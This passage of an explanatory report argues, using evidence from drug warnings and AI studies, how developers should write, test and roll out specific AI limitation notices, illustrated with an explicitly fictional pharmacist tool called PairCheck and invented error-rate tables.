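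Developers change their models within months, so a warning can outlast the failure it describes. People may then avoid a task that the new version does well, a spillover between versions. They may also ignore new warnings if the old ones were often out of date. Release dates do not always show when a system changed. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) tracked an AI agent used for interviews and found that the largest jump in its quality came seven weeks after the last update to the live product. The researchers could not explain the jump using the record of changes.

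Agents carry out tasks by themselves and may take many steps that their users never see. Developers often make agents ask for permission, but people learn to approve requests without checking them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request was hard to judge because it showed a command instead of its effect. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Over seven months, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while they put less effort into their comments. Better code could explain part of the rise, but approval of human-written code fell over the same period.

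Agents therefore make neglect more likely. They may also make collapse more harmful, because a person who switches an agent off loses all its useful work.

On balance, neglect is the main danger for an everyday AI notice, while collapse is a greater danger for a rare and alarming one.

### Five rules for writing a disclosure

The strength ratings here are judgements about how well the evidence supports each rule for AI, not just for drugs.

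| Rule | Evidence from medicine | Evidence from AI | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the failing task and the action to take | Advice to avoid a use often reduced it; advice to monitor did little | Descriptions of weak spots clearly helped on one of six weak groups | Moderate |
| Say where the system is still reliable | Use also fell among patients the warnings did not single out | No direct test | Weak |
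| Give error rates against the realistic alternative | Some replacements were worse than the original drug | One experiment found a benefit from stating an error rate, but none tested a comparison | Weak |
| Reserve prominence for serious risks | Doctors override most constant alerts | People click through repeated requests from agents | Moderate |
| Add an expiry date and announce fixes | Varenicline use recovered slowly after its warning ended | No direct test | Weak |

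The Scottish antipsychotic warnings illustrate the first rule. Guthrie and colleagues found that prescribing fell immediately only after the letter that told doctors what to do. AI users also preferred instructions in the survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. About four people liked "Verify the results" for each person who disliked it, compared with 1.5 for "AI can make mistakes", and some respondents wanted to know how to check. The survey measured only preferences, so the drug evidence is stronger.

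Telling people about the quality of AI systems does not necessarily make them use AI less. In *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), people could make a decision themselves or delegate it to one of several AIs, some of which were poor. Partial information about quality did not significantly change how often people delegated, but it increased their earnings except when poor AIs were most common. In that case, full information increased both delegation and earnings. The experiment tested a choice between systems, so it supports the second rule only indirectly. A developer should also describe an AI as reliable at a task only after testing it on that task, because people accept more errors when a signal wrongly reassures them.

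An error rate should come with a comparison, because few people can interpret the rate on its own. Ibrahim and colleagues ask what a benchmark score of 85% would mean to an everyday user. How much risk is acceptable also depends on the available alternatives. One expert quoted in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* argued that doctors accept less risk from a drug combination when an easy alternative exists.

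Some evidence for the fourth rule comes from a comparison of two hospitals by Paterno and colleagues, described in *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital whose software sorted alerts by severity, and 34% at the hospital whose software did not. The 100% rate suggests that the first hospital's software may have blocked those orders, so the difference may not be entirely because sorting made clinicians pay more attention. For AI agents, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends stronger warnings before actions that are hard to undo.

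The case for putting expiry dates on AI notices rests mainly on reasoning, as no published experiment appears to have tested whether they help. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend telling users when developers change a model in response to feedback, so that users can adjust their expectations.

### Rewriting "may make mistakes"

PairCheck is a fictional AI tool that helps pharmacists check for drug interactions and adjust doses. Its current notice reads "PairCheck may make mistakes. Check important results." The developer has compared PairCheck with pharmacists who look up the same questions in a standard database. The table shows the invented results for a typical month.

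| Task | Checks | Wrong with PairCheck | Wrong with the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prescription drugs | 8,500 | 85 (1%) | 255 (3%) |
| A drug and a herbal product | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 80 (8%) |
| Drug doses in kidney disease | 500 | 75 (15%) | 25 (5%) |
| All tasks | 10,000 | 360 (3.6%) | 360 (3.6%) |

The two methods have the same overall error rate, so that rate gives pharmacists no reason to prefer either. But if pharmacists use PairCheck for pairs of prescription drugs and the database for everything else, the total falls from 360 errors to 190. It stays at 360 if they all ignore the notice or all abandon PairCheck for the database.

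The new notice has five parts:

| New wording | What it is meant to change |
|---|---|
| "Do not use PairCheck for herbal products or for doses in kidney disease. Use the interaction database." | Pharmacists move the two weak tasks to a better method |
| "PairCheck gets 20% of herbal checks and 15% of kidney doses wrong. With the database, pharmacists get 8% and 5% wrong." | They have a reason to do the extra work, which reduces neglect |
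| "Keep using PairCheck for two prescription drugs. It is wrong 1% of the time, compared with 3% for the database." | They do not abandon the task that PairCheck does best |
| "We tested version 4 in November 2026. This notice expires on 28 February 2027, or sooner if we change the model." | They can tell whether the warning still applies, and the developer has to test again |
| "We will announce here when we fix either problem." | They know when to return to PairCheck for these tasks |

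Pharmacists should see the full notice when they first open the tool and whenever the developer revises it. After that, the tool should show only the first part, and only when someone enters a herbal product or a dose for a patient with kidney disease, which would be 15% of checks instead of all of them. The developer should keep full-screen warnings for combinations that could kill a patient.

Real error rates would be harder to establish because experts first have to agree on what counts as an error. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compares three drug-interaction databases and calls for a shared definition of a clinically relevant interaction and a common way to rate severity.

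### Testing before release

Passi and colleagues recommend testing with actual users on relevant tasks. PairCheck's developer could randomly assign 300 pharmacists to no notice, the old notice or the new one, and ask each to assess 40 invented patients. PairCheck would give wrong answers for ten of them, mostly on the two weak tasks. The other 30 would show whether the notice makes pharmacists reject correct answers.

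The pharmacists should have access to the database, as they would at work. The researchers can then record whether the pharmacists doubt an answer, look it up, find the error and change their decision. Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring these steps separately. The developer should plant errors only in invented patient cases.

### Testing after release

No published field trial appears to have randomly assigned real users to different limitation disclosures and recorded how often they relied on right and wrong answers. The closest study is *Safety Nudges*, which followed 45 frequent chatbot users for two weeks in 2026. A second AI model checked each answer for problems such as possible hallucinations, but users saw its flags only in the second week.

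People asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of flagged answers when the flag was hidden and 10.8% when it was visible. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.32), yet 44 of the 45 participants said the tool had made them more aware of potential harms. The researchers counted only people's next message to the chatbot, so they would have missed a search in another browser tab. The study also had no separate comparison group. The model flagged about 44% of answers, which made the flags much less selective than PairCheck's notice would be. Some participants felt reassured when an answer had no flag.

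Technology companies already know how to run a better test. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta bases product decisions on A/B tests, which compare versions of a product. PairCheck's developer could give the new notice to a random half of pharmacies for six weeks while the others keep the old one. Assigning whole pharmacies prevents colleagues in the same shop from seeing different notices. The comparison group is essential because the model or the mix of patients might also change during those weeks.

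Withholding the new notice is acceptable only if the known errors are unlikely to cause serious harm. If those errors could kill someone, the developer should immediately warn every pharmacy or disable the task, and use the trial to compare two versions of the warning.

The developer should record four things:

- **Right and wrong answers that pharmacists act on.** Experts review a random sample without knowing which notice the pharmacy had.
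- **Use on the two named tasks.** This shows whether pharmacists follow the advice.
- **Use on pairs of prescription drugs.** A fall here is spillover.
- **What pharmacists do instead.** Database records show lookups, and a short question to a random sample of pharmacists can identify phone calls, other AI tools and cases where nobody checked.

The total number of prescriptions in each category has to come from the pharmacies' own records, because PairCheck only logs the questions it receives. The developer should also count errors per 1,000 prescriptions, not per use of PairCheck. Pharmacists who still use it for herbal products after the notice may be less careful than those who stopped, so errors per use could rise even if the notice works.

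For general chatbots, logs can also show signs of overreliance. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) identified five patterns, including copying whole paragraphs and skipping the step of understanding the task.

### When to stop the rollout

The developer should set the stopping rule before the rollout starts. For PairCheck it could be:

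| Result in pharmacies with the new notice | Decision |
|---|---|
| PairCheck use on pairs of prescription drugs falls by at least 5 percentage points, relative to the comparison group | Withdraw the notice and rewrite it |
| At least 15% of pharmacists who avoid PairCheck on a named task check nothing instead | Withdraw the notice and add a direct link to the database |
| After six weeks, pharmacists act on wrong answers in the named tasks less than 20% less often than the comparison group | Disable those tasks in PairCheck |
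| The notice contributes to one serious injury | Pause immediately and investigate |
| None of these | Give the notice to every pharmacy |

The 5-point limit is strict because pairs of prescription drugs make up most of the checks. Moving 10% of these checks to the database would add 17 errors a month, as many as moving 10% of the named checks would prevent. The notice therefore helps only if PairCheck use falls by a larger proportion on the named tasks than on prescription pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75%, the developer would need about 65 pharmacies in each group, each with 100 relevant prescriptions. This assumes that prescriptions from the same pharmacy are modestly similar (an intraclass correlation of 0.05).

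The 15% limit depends on how often pharmacists are wrong when they check nothing. If they get 48% of herbal questions and 45% of kidney doses wrong, the notice would do net harm once 30% of those who avoid PairCheck for herbal products check nothing, or 25% of those who avoid it for kidney doses. A 15% limit lets the developer act well before either point.

The developer should test for spillover and missing checks every two weeks. Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely, but a false alarm does less harm than months of missing checks.

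### Could specific disclosures help people misuse AI?

A precise description of a weakness can help someone exploit it. If a bank reveals that its fraud detector misses transfers below a certain amount, criminals will keep their transfers below that amount. The developer should tell the bank privately and fix the detector.

Most limitations are different because the person who triggers the error is also the person it harms. For example, knowing that PairCheck is bad at herbal products gives an attacker no obvious advantage. A developer can usually name the task and the safer action without publishing the exact inputs that cause the failure. A public notice is unsuitable when even naming the task would help an attacker.

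### What if developers do not know where their systems fail?

Developers will never have a complete list of an AI system's failures, just as drug regulators never have a complete list of a drug's risks. For AI, the remaining failures may also become harder to find as models become more capable, because their errors can look more convincing, as Ibrahim and colleagues warn.

A developer can still publish the failures it knows about and state which common tasks it has not tested. For PairCheck, it might add "We have not tested PairCheck for children's doses." This gives pharmacists less information than an error rate would, but makes them less likely to assume an untested task is safe. The developer can then use expert reviews and user reports to decide what to test next.

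### Would it be better to fix the system?

Changing an AI system to avoid a known limitation usually prevents more errors than disclosing it. If PairCheck sent every herbal and kidney question straight to the database, errors would fall from 360 to 190 a month, even if no one read a notice. If it relied on a notice instead, and pharmacists followed it for only 40% of those questions, 292 errors a month would remain. Drug regulators have also found that withdrawing a drug reduces its use far more than telling doctors to be aware of a risk.

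Software can also check some outputs before anyone sees them. *AURA* (2026) describes an AI system that engineers use to diagnose problems with recommendation software. The system sometimes produced identifiers that did not exist in its data, so its developers added a step that removes any identifier missing from the input. This works because software can compare the identifiers with a definite list, but there is no similar list for checking whether a chatbot's career advice is good.

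Other measures make people think before they accept an answer. Srinivasan and Thomason found that forced pauses reduced overreliance when people trusted the AI highly, but did not reduce underreliance when trust was low. Passi and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI-written criticism helped people find 50% more mistakes in AI-written summaries, though they warn that such criticism can lower people's opinion of the summaries.

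Developers should fix or block dangerous failures where they can, check outputs automatically where a reliable standard exists, and disclose the problems that remain.
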